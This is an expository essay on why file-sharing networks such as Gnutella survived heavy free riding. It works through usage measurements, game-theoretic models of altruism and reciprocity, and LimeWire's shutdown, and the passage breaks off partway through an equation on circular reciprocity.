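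Adar and Huberman thought that this concentration put the main contributors at risk. Users believed they were safe because the record industry couldn't sue everybody, but Adar and Huberman argued that it could instead go after the few computers that served most of the files.

The amount of material available also overstates how much users chose to share. Some of it came from companies that wanted the networks to fail. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of Kazaa, where companies had planted decoys named after popular songs. For most of the seven songs studied, more than half of the copies were corrupted. Other files were available only because a program had shared them by default.

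Even so, no count came close to zero sharing. In August 2000, Adar and Huberman found more than 11,000 computers offering files in a single day. On June 13, 2005, the crawler found about 336,000 computers sharing an average of 334 files each. They were offering some 104 million files, and they would have made up 15% of the network even if every computer the crawler failed to contact had been a free rider. This minimum doesn't depend on any assumption about firewalls, because the crawler obtained the file lists directly.

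## How could networks keep running with so many free riders?

A file-sharing network keeps running if its sharers can send out as many files as its users want to download. A small minority may be able to do that, so the percentage of users who share nothing is a poor guide to whether the network will survive.

### How much work the sharers had

Suppose that 1,000 people use a network, each wants one 4-megabyte song a day, and 150 of them share. The other 85% are free riders, which is the highest rate anyone reported for Gnutella. The sharers have to send 4,000 megabytes a day between them, or about 27 megabytes each. At an upload speed of 128 kilobits a second, one song takes 250 seconds, so each sharer spends only about 28 minutes a day uploading.

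| Users who share | Free riders | Songs each sharer sends per day | Upload time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 8 minutes |
| 150 | 85% | 6.7 | 28 minutes |
| 50 | 95% | 20 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 10 | 99% | 100 | 6 hours 57 minutes |
| 3 | 99.7% | 333 | 23 hours 9 minutes |

Each sharer's daily burden grows by only 24 minutes as free riding rises from zero to 85%, then by another six and a half hours as free riding rises from 85% to 99%.

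The table assumes that requests spread evenly over the sharers, but on Gnutella they did not. If ten of the 150 sharers serve half the requests, each of the ten sends 50 songs a day, which takes about three and a half hours. The other 140 need only 15 minutes each. The free-riding rate is still 85%, but the network depends heavily on ten people. If they left, the remaining 140 could carry the whole load in about 30 minutes each, as long as they had the songs people wanted. Losing the top sharers may therefore reduce the choice of music more than the capacity to deliver it.

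The sharers also have to be online when the requests come in. Gnutella visits averaged about 47 minutes in the September 2002 logs of Asvanund and colleagues, long enough to send 11 songs at this speed. About half of the Napster and Gnutella visits that Saroiu and colleagues timed in 2001 lasted an hour or less, and an hour is enough to send 14 songs. If each of the 150 sharers made one such visit a day, together they could send about 1,700 to 2,100 songs, well above the 1,000 that people want. The margin would shrink if most requests came in the evening and many sharers logged on in the morning.

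### Free riders and the size of the library

In *Club Formation by Rational Sharing*, Ng, Chiu and Lin model a network's survival separately from its members' generosity. People join a network if they are likely to find what they want there, and some of them bring files of their own. The network is viable if it would start to grow from empty after the slightest push. Free riders don't affect viability, because they add nothing to the library and, when files can be copied without loss, take nothing away from it.

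To check whether a network is viable, multiply four numbers:

- the number of people willing to contribute,
- the average number of files each would share,
- the efficiency of the search, from 0 to 1,
- the overlap between supply and demand, which is the chance that a randomly chosen shared file is the one a randomly chosen request is for.

A network can keep running if the number of contributors, multiplied by the songs each one shares, the overlap between songs offered and wanted, and the chance that a search succeeds, is above 1. With 100 equally popular songs, the overlap is 0.01. If each contributor shares five songs and search is perfect, 21 contributors are enough, whether there are ten free riders or ten thousand. If everyone offers and wants songs from the same ten, all equally popular, three contributors are enough. If nobody has anything the others want, no number of contributors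 is enough.

This explains how a network can keep running with free riders, but not why anyone contributes. Ng and colleagues also show that an empty network cannot get going without some initial content and some benefit from contributing, such as better search results. Their model leaves out the bandwidth that free riders use.

They add that a network's success encourages free riding. A user who already finds nearly everything has little to gain by contributing, so people who shared when the network offered less may stop as it improves. On this account, a rising share of free riders can be a sign that a network is doing well.

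### Sharing to speed up one's own downloads

In *The Virtual Commons*, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2008) proposed a selfish reason to share on a network that doesn't reward sharing. Ana wants a song that only Carla has. Ben wants a different song, which both Ana and Carla have. If Ana doesn't share, Ben has to ask Carla, and he and Ana compete for Carla's upload connection. If Ana shares, Ben may download from her instead, and she then gets her song sooner.

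Jian and MacKie-Mason call this the "offload effect" and model it as a game. Each user decides whether to share, at a fixed cost, and then asks for one song. The network sends each request to a randomly chosen sharer, and a sharer who receives several requests serves only one, picked at random. Like Krishnan and colleagues, they assume that every user has something every other user wants.

Take ten users and a song worth one dollar to each. The number who share in equilibrium depends on the cost of sharing:

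- *Below about 3 cents, everybody shares.* Even when the other nine are sharing, the tenth gains about 3 cents by drawing requests away from them.
- *Between about 3 and 11 cents, some share and some free ride.* At a cost of 4.5 cents, seven people share. The seventh gains about 5 cents by sharing, but an eighth would gain only about 4. The three free riders have exactly the same preferences as the seven sharers. They hold back because enough other people are sharing already.
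- *Above about 11 cents, nobody shares.* The gain never reaches the cost, however few sharers there are.

The effect can't start a network from nothing. Someone who shares alone has no other sharer to relieve and so gains nothing, which means that an empty library remains an equilibrium even when sharing is only a slight burden. Jian and MacKie-Mason avoid this case by assuming that at least two people already share.

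Krishnan and colleagues also found that the best outcome for the group sometimes includes free riders. In the ten-user game, the eighth sharer raises the total value of everyone's downloads by about 39 cents, the ninth by 33 and the tenth by 28. If sharing costs 35 cents, the group does best with eight sharers, because a ninth would add less than that. If it costs 4.5 cents, the group would do best with all ten sharing, but only seven do. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that, in general, a network without outside incentives will have more free riding than is best for its users, and they suggest giving better service to people who contribute. Their results also hold in a version of the model where downloads create new copies over time.

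Jian and MacKie-Mason doubt that the offload effect is large enough to explain much sharing. On a crowded network every sharer is busy, so k sharers deliver k songs, and one more sharer raises the total to k + 1. Everyone requesting a song has a chance at the extra one, so the new sharer's own chance of getting a song rises by a proportion that tends to 1/k as the network grows. With 30 other sharers, that is about 3.3%.

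If 1,000 people want songs and 30 share, a free rider has about a 3.0% chance of getting one, and sharing raises it to about 3.1%. For a song worth a dollar, the gain is a tenth of a cent. Jian and MacKie-Mason had not measured the cost of sharing, so they could only judge it implausible that so small a gain would motivate many people. That seems right for large networks, because the gain shrinks as more people share, while a risk such as being sued may not. The effect might matter more among collectors of rare recordings, where only two or three people have what the others want. Jian and MacKie-Mason looked for a better explanation in generalised reciprocity, where people help one person and receive help from another.

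### The warning of collapse

After counting Gnutella's free riders in August 2000, Adar and Huberman warned of the "possible collapse of such systems". They expected service to degrade in two ways. The few computers that answered most requests could handle only a limited number of downloads at once, so they would stay full and turn other people away. Searches also travelled only a limited number of steps, so more and more files would be out of reach as the network grew. Adar and Huberman allowed that free riders helped by passing along other people's messages, but thought this help brought diminishing returns. They feared that eventually so few people would add anything new and good that the network would become useless.

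Felix Stalder, who wrote the Telepolis article on the study, disagreed. In a text posted to the nettime mailing list on 3 September, Stalder (2000) argued that Hardin's pasture was the wrong comparison. Copying doesn't use up a file, so a digital commons can withstand far more taking than a physical one. A wider choice of files makes a network more attractive to all its users, even if the number of users grows faster than the number of files. He pointed out that no file-sharing system had yet suffered a tragedy of the commons. But he worried that files were concentrated on a few computers, which left the network open to lawsuits and technical attacks.

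Two weeks earlier, on the same mailing list, Cisler (2000) had already pointed out the weak point in this argument in *Tragedy of the digital commons*. He wrote that digital copies may be inexhaustible, but delivering them takes limited bandwidth and server capacity.

Gnutella had just run short of bandwidth. *A Resource-Based Assessment of the Gnutella File-Sharing Network* (Pavlov and Saeed, 2003) describes the "Napster Flood" of 26–28 July 2000, when users who were worried about Napster's legal future moved to Gnutella and the search rate doubled. Searches returned fewer results, downloads often failed and many newcomers left. Some observers concluded that a network with this design could never grow large.

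The flood is weak evidence that free riding was to blame, though. Each Gnutella search went out across many other people's connections, so a network in which everyone shared would also have slowed when its searches doubled. Free riding would have made things worse by leaving fewer computers to serve downloads.

Pavlov and Saeed built free riding into a computer simulation of Gnutella in which people join when the network works well and leave when it is slow. When every member contributes all their files and bandwidth, the network grows exponentially. When members contribute a smaller fraction as the network gets bigger, membership swings up and down and settles at a small size. Making searches more efficient attracts more users but doesn't stop the swings. Pavlov and Saeed use "collapse" loosely, to mean a steep fall in membership rather than an outcome where nobody shares.

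The simulation reproduced the general trend in Gnutella's size from January 2001 to February 2002, but its long-run forecast depends on the assumption that people contribute less as a network grows. Pavlov and Saeed took this assumption from research on group size and communities, not from measurements of Gnutella. They also report that the real network grew from about 2,000 users in November 2000 to about 48,000 in May 2001, after technical changes had reduced traffic.

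### What became of Gnutella

Rasti, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2006), in *On the Long-term Evolution of the Two-Tier Gnutella Overlay*, found that the network quadrupled between October 2004 and January 2006, to more than three million computers online at once. Estimates of free riding in 2004 and 2005 range from 15% to 85%, but the network grew whatever the true level was.

Engineers did a good deal to keep Gnutella running. Twice in 2005, ordinary computers had trouble finding an ultrapeer with room for them, so too many promoted themselves to ultrapeers. Both times the proportion of ultrapeers later fell back to normal, and Rasti and colleagues connect the second recovery with a new version of LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program. Most LimeWire users installed a new version within two months of its release, so the company could repair the whole network quickly.

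This also made the network dependent on one company. LimeWire accounted for 75% to 85% of the ultrapeers in those years. In May 2010 a US federal court found its maker, Lime Wire, liable for inducing copyright infringement. The firm then consented to a permanent injunction, as Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010) explains, and the court issued it on 26 October 2010.

The blog Freedom to Tinker reported in 2011 that recent versions of LimeWire stopped working whenever the company announced an update, until the user installed it. Lime Wire announced an update but never released it, which shut off most of its users. Many of them gave up Gnutella altogether, while a substantial number switched to a similar program called FrostWire.

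The company had also protected the network from spam by sending its users' programs a list of computers to avoid. The last list it sent was empty. Spammers soon returned, including some who wanted to block the sharing of copyrighted music, and in June 2011 the makers of FrostWire announced that they would drop Gnutella and concentrate on BitTorrent, a rival system. More sharing would not have helped, because the problem was what people added to the network. The filtering had been a public good that the company funded through advertising and sales of a "pro" version, and no user took over the job.

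The injunction abruptly reduced file sharing in the United States, according to surveys by the market research firm NPD. *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* reports that 16% of US internet users were on peer-to-peer services in the last quarter of 2007, 12% in the third quarter of 2010 and 9% in the quarter when LimeWire closed. Among people who downloaded music through these services, LimeWire's share fell from 56% before the closure to 32% in the quarter of the closure, when it was available only in October. MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered, peer-to-peer music sharing declines* (2011) reports that FrostWire's share rose over the same period from 10% to 21%, and that of the BitTorrent program uTorrent from 8% to 12%.

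An NPD analyst quoted by Digital Trends credited the closure with "a powerful and immediate effect". SiliconANGLE (2011) objected that much of the decline came earlier, and that the survey ignored other ways of getting music, such as YouTube and upload sites. The figures fit both an immediate effect and an earlier decline, since four of the seven percentage points came in the nearly three years before the closure and three in a single quarter around it. Free riding is one possible explanation for the slower, earlier decline, but the surveys can't test it because they cover all peer-to-peer services and didn't measure sharing.

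Rival services are a better-documented cause of decline, at least for the years after LimeWire. In NPD's 2012 study, which Big Think summarised, 40% of respondents had stopped or reduced their use of peer-to-peer services. Half of those who cut back on illegal downloading gave free streaming as one reason, and some mentioned that sites had shut down. These reasons were self-reported, and someone who left because songs had become hard to find might well have named streaming too.

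There is some evidence that free riding harmed Gnutella. *Free Riding on Gnutella Revisited* reported in 2005 that the network's overall performance was getting worse, and called the result a "metatragedy" of the commons. But the network had not collapsed, and was growing quickly at the time. If free riding had later caused a collapse, we would expect the library to have shrunk while people were still searching it, and users to have then left because they found nothing. The best-known counts of Gnutella's free riders end in 2005, so nobody can rule out that this happened to some extent between then and 2010. However, the largest recorded loss of users came when a company obeyed a court order and switched off its customers' software.

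Stalder's fear of legal attack, which Adar and Huberman shared, was therefore closer to what happened than the fear that networks would run out of files. But the record companies targeted the maker of the main program, not the few users who held most of the files. Napster also shut down after losing in court, while its users were still trading songs.

Gnutella did not disappear either. Carlino, in *Gnutella Explanation*, describes a boom, a plateau of almost a decade and then a small remnant. Volunteers still maintain gtk-gnutella, a program for the network. Its web page, *The Most Efficient Gnutella Client*, announces a new version on 12 October 2026 and says people can still use the program to share, search and download.

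## Can altruism explain the sharing?

A small minority of users could keep a file-sharing network supplied, but each of them still gave up bandwidth, and later risked a lawsuit, for the benefit of strangers. They may have done so out of altruism, which is a preference for others' benefit, or for the act of giving, that is strong enough to affect a person's choices. In the ten-user game, a user who shares loses 1, but an altruistic user also gets some satisfaction from sharing. If that satisfaction is worth more than 1, sharing is the better choice.

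### Concern for others and warm glow

Someone may share because other people will benefit, or because giving feels good in itself. The economist James Andreoni formally modeled the second motive in 1989 and called it warm glow. Feldman and Chuang's survey *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* uses his idea to explain why some people share files without any reward.

Altruism and warm glow can lead to different choices. Suppose sharing a song lowers Ana's own payoff by 1, nobody else offers the song, and sharing it would raise the other users' payoffs by 3.6 in total. If she gives other people's gains 30% of the weight she gives her own, sharing is worth 1.08 to her, so she shares. Now suppose that twenty people already offer the song, and her copy would only speed up downloads a little, adding 0.5 to the others' payoffs. That is worth 0.15 to her, so she doesn't share.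 Someone who gets a warm glow worth 1.2 from sharing would share in both cases, since the glow doesn't depend on whether anyone needed the copy.

Adar and Huberman found that most of the sharing computers they logged on Gnutella never answered a search. Even allowing for searches that Adar and Huberman missed, many people were probably offering files that few others wanted. This fits warm glow better than concern for others, but it would also make sense if people never looked at what their program was sharing.

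A clearer case comes from SETI@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, report that contributors worked hard to reach the top of the project's rankings, and that some returned fake results instead of doing the computations. Anyone who wanted the search to succeed had no reason to fake results. But a ranking is a kind of reward, and Gnutella had nothing like it when Adar and Huberman studied it.

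Golle and colleagues suggested that a sense of community had encouraged sharing on Napster, which offered chat rooms, a newsletter and messaging between users. They inferred this from Napster's features, not from what users told them. Asking users would help, but someone whose program shared files by default might later sincerely describe this as generosity.

### Altruists who share whatever others do

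In their first analysis of Napster, Golle and colleagues left out altruism and predicted that no one would share files. When they added it, they divided users into altruists, who value the satisfaction of contributing more than the disk space and bandwidth it takes, and everyone else, who value it less.

Altruists share heavily and download heavily whatever other people do, so this is their dominant strategy. The others keep the dominant strategy they had before, which is to share nothing and download heavily. The equilibrium therefore contains both sharers and free riders, and the library is as large as the altruists make it. (Golle and colleagues note that a third type, who share moderately, would be more realistic and would work in the same way.)

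The model makes the strong assumption that altruists' satisfaction covers the cost of bandwidth however many requests they receive. In the earlier example, with ten users and songs that cost 2 cents to send, a lone sharer pays 36 cents, but each user pays only 4 cents if everyone shares. Someone whose satisfaction from sharing is worth 50 cents shares in either case, and someone who values it at 1 cent never does. Someone who values it at 20 cents would lose 16 cents by sharing alone but gain 16 cents if everyone shared, and so has no dominant strategy and fits neither type.

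### When generosity depends on the load

*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users of this in-between kind. Each user has a fixed level of generosity, known only to that user, and compares it with the current cost of contributing. If a fraction x of the users contribute, each contributor's cost is 1/x. One way to read this is that everyone wants one song a day, so each sharer sends one song a day if everybody shares, two if half do, and ten if a tenth do. A user's generosity is then the most songs a day they are willing to send.

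Loiseau (2016), in *Incentives in online systems I*, a set of lecture slides, works with the case in which generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum m. The fraction of users whose generosity is below 1/x is then (1/x) ÷ m, or 1/(mx), and everyone else contributes. At an equilibrium, the fraction who want to contribute must equal the fraction who are contributing:

x = 1 − 1/(mx)

Multiplying by x and rearranging gives

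x² − x + 1/m = 0

which has the solutions

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4/m)) ÷ 2

If m is below 4, the number under the square root is negative and there is no solution, so the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody shares. This is always an equilibrium in a large network, because someone who shared alone would have to serve everybody.

Suppose m is 3 and everyone starts out sharing. Each person sends one song a day, which is too much for the least generous third, so they stop. The remaining two-thirds now send 1.5 songs each, and sharing falls to half of the users. Those users send two songs each, and sharing falls to a third. They would then have to send three songs each, more than anyone is willing to send, so the library empties, even though two-thirds of the users would have been happy to share if everybody else had.

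If m is 5, there are two equilibria with sharing, at 72% and 28%. If everyone shares at first, the fraction falls to 80%, then 75%, then 73%, and settles at just over 72%. If it starts at 30%, it rises to 33%, 40%, 50% and so on, and settles at the same level. If it starts at 25%, each sharer has to send four songs, only 20% are willing, and at the next step nobody is. The 72% equilibrium is stable, because the network returns to it after a small disturbance, but any disturbance from the unstable 28% equilibrium sends the network up to 72% or down to zero.

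| Most generous user's limit (m) | Average limit | Users who share, stable equilibrium | Sharing below this level dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 songs | 0% | any level |
| 4 | 2 songs | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 songs | 72% | 28% |
| 6 | 3 songs | 79% | 21% |
| 10 | 5 songs | 89% | 11% |
| 20 | 10 songs | 95% | 5% |

Above the threshold, further increases in generosity add fewer and fewer sharers. Raising m from 4 to 5 adds 22 percentage points to the proportion who share, while raising it from 10 to 20 adds six.

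The value of the music doesn't appear in the equation, so users would make the same decisions if songs were ten times as valuable, even though everyone would lose ten times as much from a collapse. Loiseau notes that a network can collapse even if taking part brings large benefits. Feldman and colleagues therefore conclude that a network of ungenerous users needs intervention, such as worse service for free riders.

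### Does the threshold fit real networks?

With generosity spread evenly, the stable level of sharing is either zero or at least 50%. A network in which 15% of users share nothing fits this if m is a little under 8. Under the same assumption, a network can't be stable with 66% or 85% free riders, the rates in two of the Gnutella counts.

Other distributions of generosity can produce such a network. Suppose 15% of users would send up to ten songs a day and nobody else would send any. The 15% then send about 6.7 songs each, which is within their limit. This equilibrium is stable as long as at least a tenth of all users keep sharing. It resembles the measured networks, where a few people did most of the sharing. But the distribution was chosen here to give that result, and nobody measured users' generosity separately.

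The formula also treats sharing as all or nothing. In practice, sharers can limit how much bandwidth they give away, as *Olson's Paradox Revisited* (Dejean, Pénard and Suire, 2011) points out for BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system. If users in the network with m equal to 3 could each set a limit equal to their own generosity, no one would have a reason to stop sharing when others do. The average user is willing to send 1.5 songs a day and wants one, so the network could meet everyone's requests. The network in the model collapses because users who are willing to send one song a day must choose between sending two and sending none.

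### When altruists discourage everyone else

Altruists can also reduce other people's contributions by making them unnecessary. Kash and colleagues studied this in systems that run on an internal currency, or scrip, which users earn by doing jobs for others and spend to have jobs done for them. In their model, one user at a time requests a service at a price of one scrip dollar, and the system picks a provider at random from those who volunteer. Ordinary users volunteer until they have saved enough for their future needs.

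Too much money can stop such a system from working. Kash and colleagues describe a babysitting co-operative on Capitol Hill in Washington whose members paid one another in coupons. After it issued too many, most couples felt rich and didn't want to babysit, so couples who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash.

Altruists have the same effect as extra money. Kash and colleagues define an altruist as anyone who always volunteers, paid or not. An altruist might enjoy providing the music that everybody is playing, or be a naive user with a good connection. With enough altruists, ordinary users get nearly everything they want for free and have no reason to earn scrip.

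In one example, each altruist can satisfy 1% of requests, a satisfied request is worth 1, doing a job costs 0.1, and each user makes one request a day. With 1,145 altruists, the chance that none can satisfy a given request is 0.99 to the power of 1,145, or about 1 in 100,000. Users value each later day slightly less, so satisfying all of a user's future requests is worth about 10,000. Satisfying the last 1 in 100,000 is therefore worth about 0.1, no more than the cost of a single job. With any more altruists, never volunteering is a dominant strategy for everyone else.

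Kash and colleagues point out that 1,145 is a small number for a large file-sharing network, but they don't limit how much an altruist can send. In a network of a million users, 1,145 altruists would each have to send about 870 songs a day, which would take 60 hours at the upload speed of 128 kilobits a second used earlier. The result is more convincing for networks with a few hundred thousand users or fewer, or with altruists who have very fast connections.

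Kash and colleagues prove that ordinary users become better off as altruists satisfy more of the requests, as long as there is no crash. Suppose that 20% of users have no scrip at any time. With no altruists, the average gain per request is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72. If altruists satisfy half of the requests for free and nothing else changes, the average rises to 0.86. If their help causes a crash, ordinary users stop working and the average falls to 0.5, which is worse than with no altruists. The remedy is to reduce the amount of scrip as the number of altruists grows.

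Such a crash is not a collapse in the sense used here, because the altruists keep providing the service. It leaves a group who always share and a larger group who never do, much like Golle and colleagues' version of Napster. This also suggests that adding a payment scheme to a network like Gnutella might have had no effect on the free riders, since they were already getting what they wanted.

### Choosing what everyone should do

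People might also share without caring about others or enjoying giving, if they reason about the game differently. Mane and Ratnaparkhi (2023), in *Peer-to-Peer Network*, apply the economist John Roemer's idea of a Kantian equilibrium to file sharing. Roemer based it on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act as they would want everyone to act. A Kantian player chooses the action that would be best if everybody took it, whereas a player in a Nash equilibrium chooses the best action given what the others are doing.

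In the earlier two-user game, Ana gets 2 if she and Ben both share and 0 if neither does. If she asks the Kantian question, she shares, and Ben shares too if he asks it. They then cooperate even though they meet only once and each cares only about their own payoff.

Kantian players don't always share, because they may do better by agreeing to share with some probability. In Mane and Ratnaparkhi's version of the game, each player gets 0 if both share, and a free rider who meets a sharer gets 1. Suppose that a lone sharer loses 0.5 and that two players who don't share lose 0.2 each. If each player shares with a probability of 64%, their average payoff is about 0.09, compared with 0 if they always share. If a lone sharer loses 1 or more, always sharing is best.

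An altruist and a Kantian may take the same action for different reasons. If Ana were an altruist who expected Ben to share nothing, she would compare his gain of 3 with her loss of 1, and share if she gave his gains more than a third of the weight she gave her own. A Kantian Ana would share even if she gave his gains no weight.

An altruist and a Kantian would act differently if sharing helped only when many people did it. If a network's search works only when at least half of the users share, an altruist who knows that hardly anyone else is sharing will keep her files to herself, since sharing them would help nobody. A Kantian will share hers anyway, because she would like everybody to share.

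According to Mane and Ratnaparkhi, the theory can describe how people do behave, how they should behave, or both. It has trouble describing Gnutella, because if everyone had been Kantian and sharing had been worthwhile for the group, nearly everyone would have shared. It can account for the free riders only if some users were Kantian and others weren't, and it doesn't predict how many were Kantian.

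### Does altruism explain too much?

Golle and colleagues' model, which has two types of user, can match any count of free riders, so no count could show that it is wrong. If 66% of users share nothing, then 34% are altruists, and if 85% share nothing, 15% are. The altruism term also includes the effect of Napster's sharing default, so a user who shared because she never changed the setting counts as an altruist.

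Ng and colleagues raise a related objection, that the threshold model doesn't explain where generosity comes from. Saying that people share because they are generous explains little if their sharing is the only evidence of their generosity.

However, altruism makes predictions if people's preferences stay the same while their circumstances change. For example, some altruists should stop sharing when it becomes more burdensome, because their altruism has limits, whereas selfish users share nothing in any case. There are signs of this on Napster, where some users with fast connections reported slow ones, apparently to avoid uploads.

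The threshold model goes further and predicts a sudden collapse. If m is 5 and the cost of sending a song rises by 20%, the fraction who share falls from 72% to 60%. A 25% rise lowers it to 50%, and any larger rise reduces it to zero. No count of Gnutella's users shows such a collapse, even though lawsuits made sharing riskier after 2003. The counts are too few and too inconsistent to rule out smaller falls.

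Altruism also makes predictions about group size, which depend on the motive. People who share only for the warm glow should share as much in a large network as in a small one. People who care about others' benefit should share less when others' sharing makes theirs unnecessary, and more when they can help more people.

Dejean and colleagues tested how size affected voluntary contribution in 42 BitTorrent communities that required registration. They counted members and files twice a day from December 2007 to February 2008. BitTorrent makes people upload while they download, but uploading afterwards, called seeding, is voluntary. The researchers measured voluntary contribution by the number of seeders per downloader, which had a median of 6.4 across observations.

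Larger communities had fewer seeders per downloader, but the difference was small. Dejean and colleagues report that doubling the membership lowers the ratio by 14%, or by 5% when they compare each community with itself over time. Those figures apply estimates for small percentage changes to a doubling, and the correct drops are about 9% and 3%. The number of different files rose slightly with membership. This looks more like warm glow than like people who stop sharing when others can do it.

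The comparison doesn't isolate altruism, though, because most of these communities had incentives to share. Many restricted or expelled members who uploaded too little compared with what they downloaded. The paper's table lists eight communities with such a rule and 34 without, but the averages are consistent only if the two counts are swapped. The communities without the rule still averaged about seven seeders per downloader, against nearly 16 in those with it. These ratios don't show how many people seeded or why. If everyone downloads for an hour and then leaves the program running for seven more, there will be seven seeders per downloader, whether people left it running out of kindness or forgot to close it.

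A study of Chinese Wikipedia by Zhang and Zhu, which Dejean and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that the number of people who benefit matters. When the authorities in mainland China blocked the site, contributors who could still reach it reduced their contributions by 42.8%. Writing took them as much effort as before, so if they had written only for the pleasure of it, they should have carried on. Losing so many fellow contributors also left more work to do, which would have encouraged people who cared about the encyclopedia to write more. The fall suggests that they wanted readers, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to help those readers or to be read by them.

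Altruism may also depend on who benefits. Golle and colleagues warned that a network run for profit might not attract the voluntary contributions that supported a free one. Dejean and colleagues considered whether a rule that enforces uploading might weaken people's own desire to contribute. They found no sign of this in the number of files, since communities with the rule had catalogues roughly 50% to 90% larger after allowing for community size and other differences. But the rule could hide a loss of goodwill, because members have to upload whether or not they want to.

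## Can reciprocity explain the sharing?

Selfish people may also share if they expect to get something back. In direct reciprocity, Ana helps Ben because he has helped or will help her. In generalised reciprocity, Ana helps Ben, and somebody else helps Ana. Neither gives a selfish player a reason to share in a game played only once, but people could use Napster and Gnutella repeatedly.

### When Ana and Ben meet again

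Suppose Ana and Ben play the earlier two-user game every week, gaining 3 for getting a song and losing 1 for sending one, and after each week they play again with probability d. *P2P File-sharing Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes that uses the same payoffs, gives both players a strategy called the grim trigger. Each shares until the other refuses, and then never shares again.

If both keep sharing, Ana gets 2 a week for an average of 1/(1 − d) weeks. If she refuses this week, she gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, because Ben stops too. Sharing is at least as good as refusing if

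2/(1 − d) ≥ 3

which means that d must be at least one third. If d is one half, Ana can expect 4 by sharing and 3 by refusing. If d is one fifth, she can expect only 2.5 by sharing, so she refuses.

If a song is worth b and costs c to send, reciprocity can sustain sharing when (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, where d is the chance of another round. This simplifies to d ≥ c/b, so the required chance falls as the cost of sending falls. If a song is worth 20 cents and costs 2 cents to send, a one-in-ten chance of another round is enough.

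Ana and Ben share only because each threatens to stop if the other does. If Ben shared unconditionally, Ana would do better to refuse every week, so unconditional sharing by both players is not an equilibrium. An outsider who watched them swap songs for a year couldn't tell whether their sharing was conditional, which makes reciprocity hard to detect from counts of shared files.

The threat stops working if the players know when the game will end. Suppose they know they will play for exactly ten weeks. In week ten, neither can be punished later for refusing, so both refuse. In week nine, each knows the other will refuse in week ten anyway, so neither gains anything by sharing and both refuse again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to week one. If the players don't know which round will be the last, the argument has no week to start from.

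Even with no known end, never sharing remains an equilibrium. If Ben refuses every week regardless of what Ana does, she loses 1 each time she shares and gets nothing for it, so she refuses too, even if d is 0.99. There are also equilibria with partial sharing. With d at 0.9, Ana and Ben could agree to share only every second week, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Selfish people could therefore sustain sharing when the game repeats, but the theory doesn't predict that they will.

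The grim trigger is also fragile, because a single dropped connection that looks like a refusal ends the sharing for good. Tit for tat is more forgiving. A player who follows it shares in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Jun and Ahamad (2005), in *Incentives in BitTorrent Induce Free Riding*, recount that tit for tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for repeated games like this one, the first with 14 entries and the second with 62.

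Accidents hurt tit for tat as well. If Ben's connection drops once, Ana refuses in the next round while Ben, copying her previous move, shares. Then he refuses and she shares, and so on. Each gets 3 in one round and −1 in the next, an average of 1 instead of 2.

### Why strangers can't keep score

Both strategies assume that Ana will meet Ben again, recognise him and know what he did last time. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) explain in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* why file-sharing networks rarely met these conditions.

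Gnutella and Kazaa could have more than 100,000 users online at once. Suppose that Ana swaps songs with one randomly chosen user a day, out of 100,000 others, at the payoffs above. Sharing lowers her payoff by 1 today and raises it by 2 each time she meets the same person again, so it is worthwhile only if she expects an average of at least 0.5 further meetings with that person. She would therefore have to expect to use the network for another 50,000 days, or about 137 years. With only nine other users, four and a half days would be enough. Feldman and colleagues note that a computer's average stay could be only minutes.

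Demand is often one-sided, too. If Ana wants something from Ben, Ben wants something from Carla and Carla wants something from Ana, no two of them can repay each other. Refusals are also hard to detect. A Gnutella user could ignore a search for a file they had, and the person searching could not tell that they had it. Finally, anyone with a bad record could come back under a new name without penalty, a practice called whitewashing.

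Feldman and colleagues simulated direct reciprocity under such conditions. In each round, every user asked for one file and handled one request. Receiving a file added 7 points to a user's score and sending one subtracted 1, so the average score was 6 if everyone helped and 0 if nobody did. At the start, a third of the users always helped, a third never did, and a third reciprocated, meaning they were more likely to help people who had given them a lot relative to what those people had taken. Users tended to switch to whichever strategy they saw scoring best.

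The average score reached 3.7 with 60 users but only 0.5 with 120. The smaller group fell short of 6 even though its free riders had all died out. If Ana happened to ask Ben for two files before he needed one from her, he refused the second, however much she had given to other people.

Direct reciprocity worked in much larger populations when users went back to people they had dealt with before, as long as few users left. A stable circle of collectors who know one another could therefore keep sharing this way, even inside a large network.

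For everyone else, Feldman and colleagues proposed pooling the records. When every user could see what every other user had given and taken, the simulated network reached nearly full cooperation at any size, and it kept working with up to about 10% of users leaving each round. But users could lie in the pooled records. When free riders vouched for one another, cooperation failed at every size, until each user gave weight only to reports that led back to people who had helped them.

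Whitewashing was harder to deal with because nobody can tell a free rider with a new name from a real newcomer. If users helped every stranger, free riders changed their names after each download and cooperation failed completely. Refusing every stranger worked with pooled records but not with private ones, because two reciprocators who met for the first time refused each other and never began to cooperate. The best policy was to help strangers about as often as recent strangers had helped.

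A network that pools records of who shares penalises people who share nothing, which gives them an incentive to contribute. Gnutella kept no such records, and its users sent files to strangers they were unlikely to meet again. Direct reciprocity may explain sharing within small circles on Gnutella, but not most of the sharing between strangers.

### Helping in a circle

Jian and MacKie-Mason looked for a form of reciprocity that doesn't need two people to repay each other. In the simplest case, Ana sends Ben a song in every round, Ben sends one to Carla, and Carla sends one to Ana. Receiving a song adds 5 to a person's payoff, sending one subtracts 1, and the probability of another round is 0.9.

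Each of the three earns 4 a round. If Ana stops sending songs, the others see this and stop as well, so from the next round on she gets nothing. In general, suppose that a user receives I songs a round and sends O songs, and that a song is worth v and costs c to send. The user keeps sharing if

(vI − cO)/(1 − d) > vI

The left side is the value of carrying on, and the right side is one last round of taking without giving. The condition simplifies to

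O/I < dv/c

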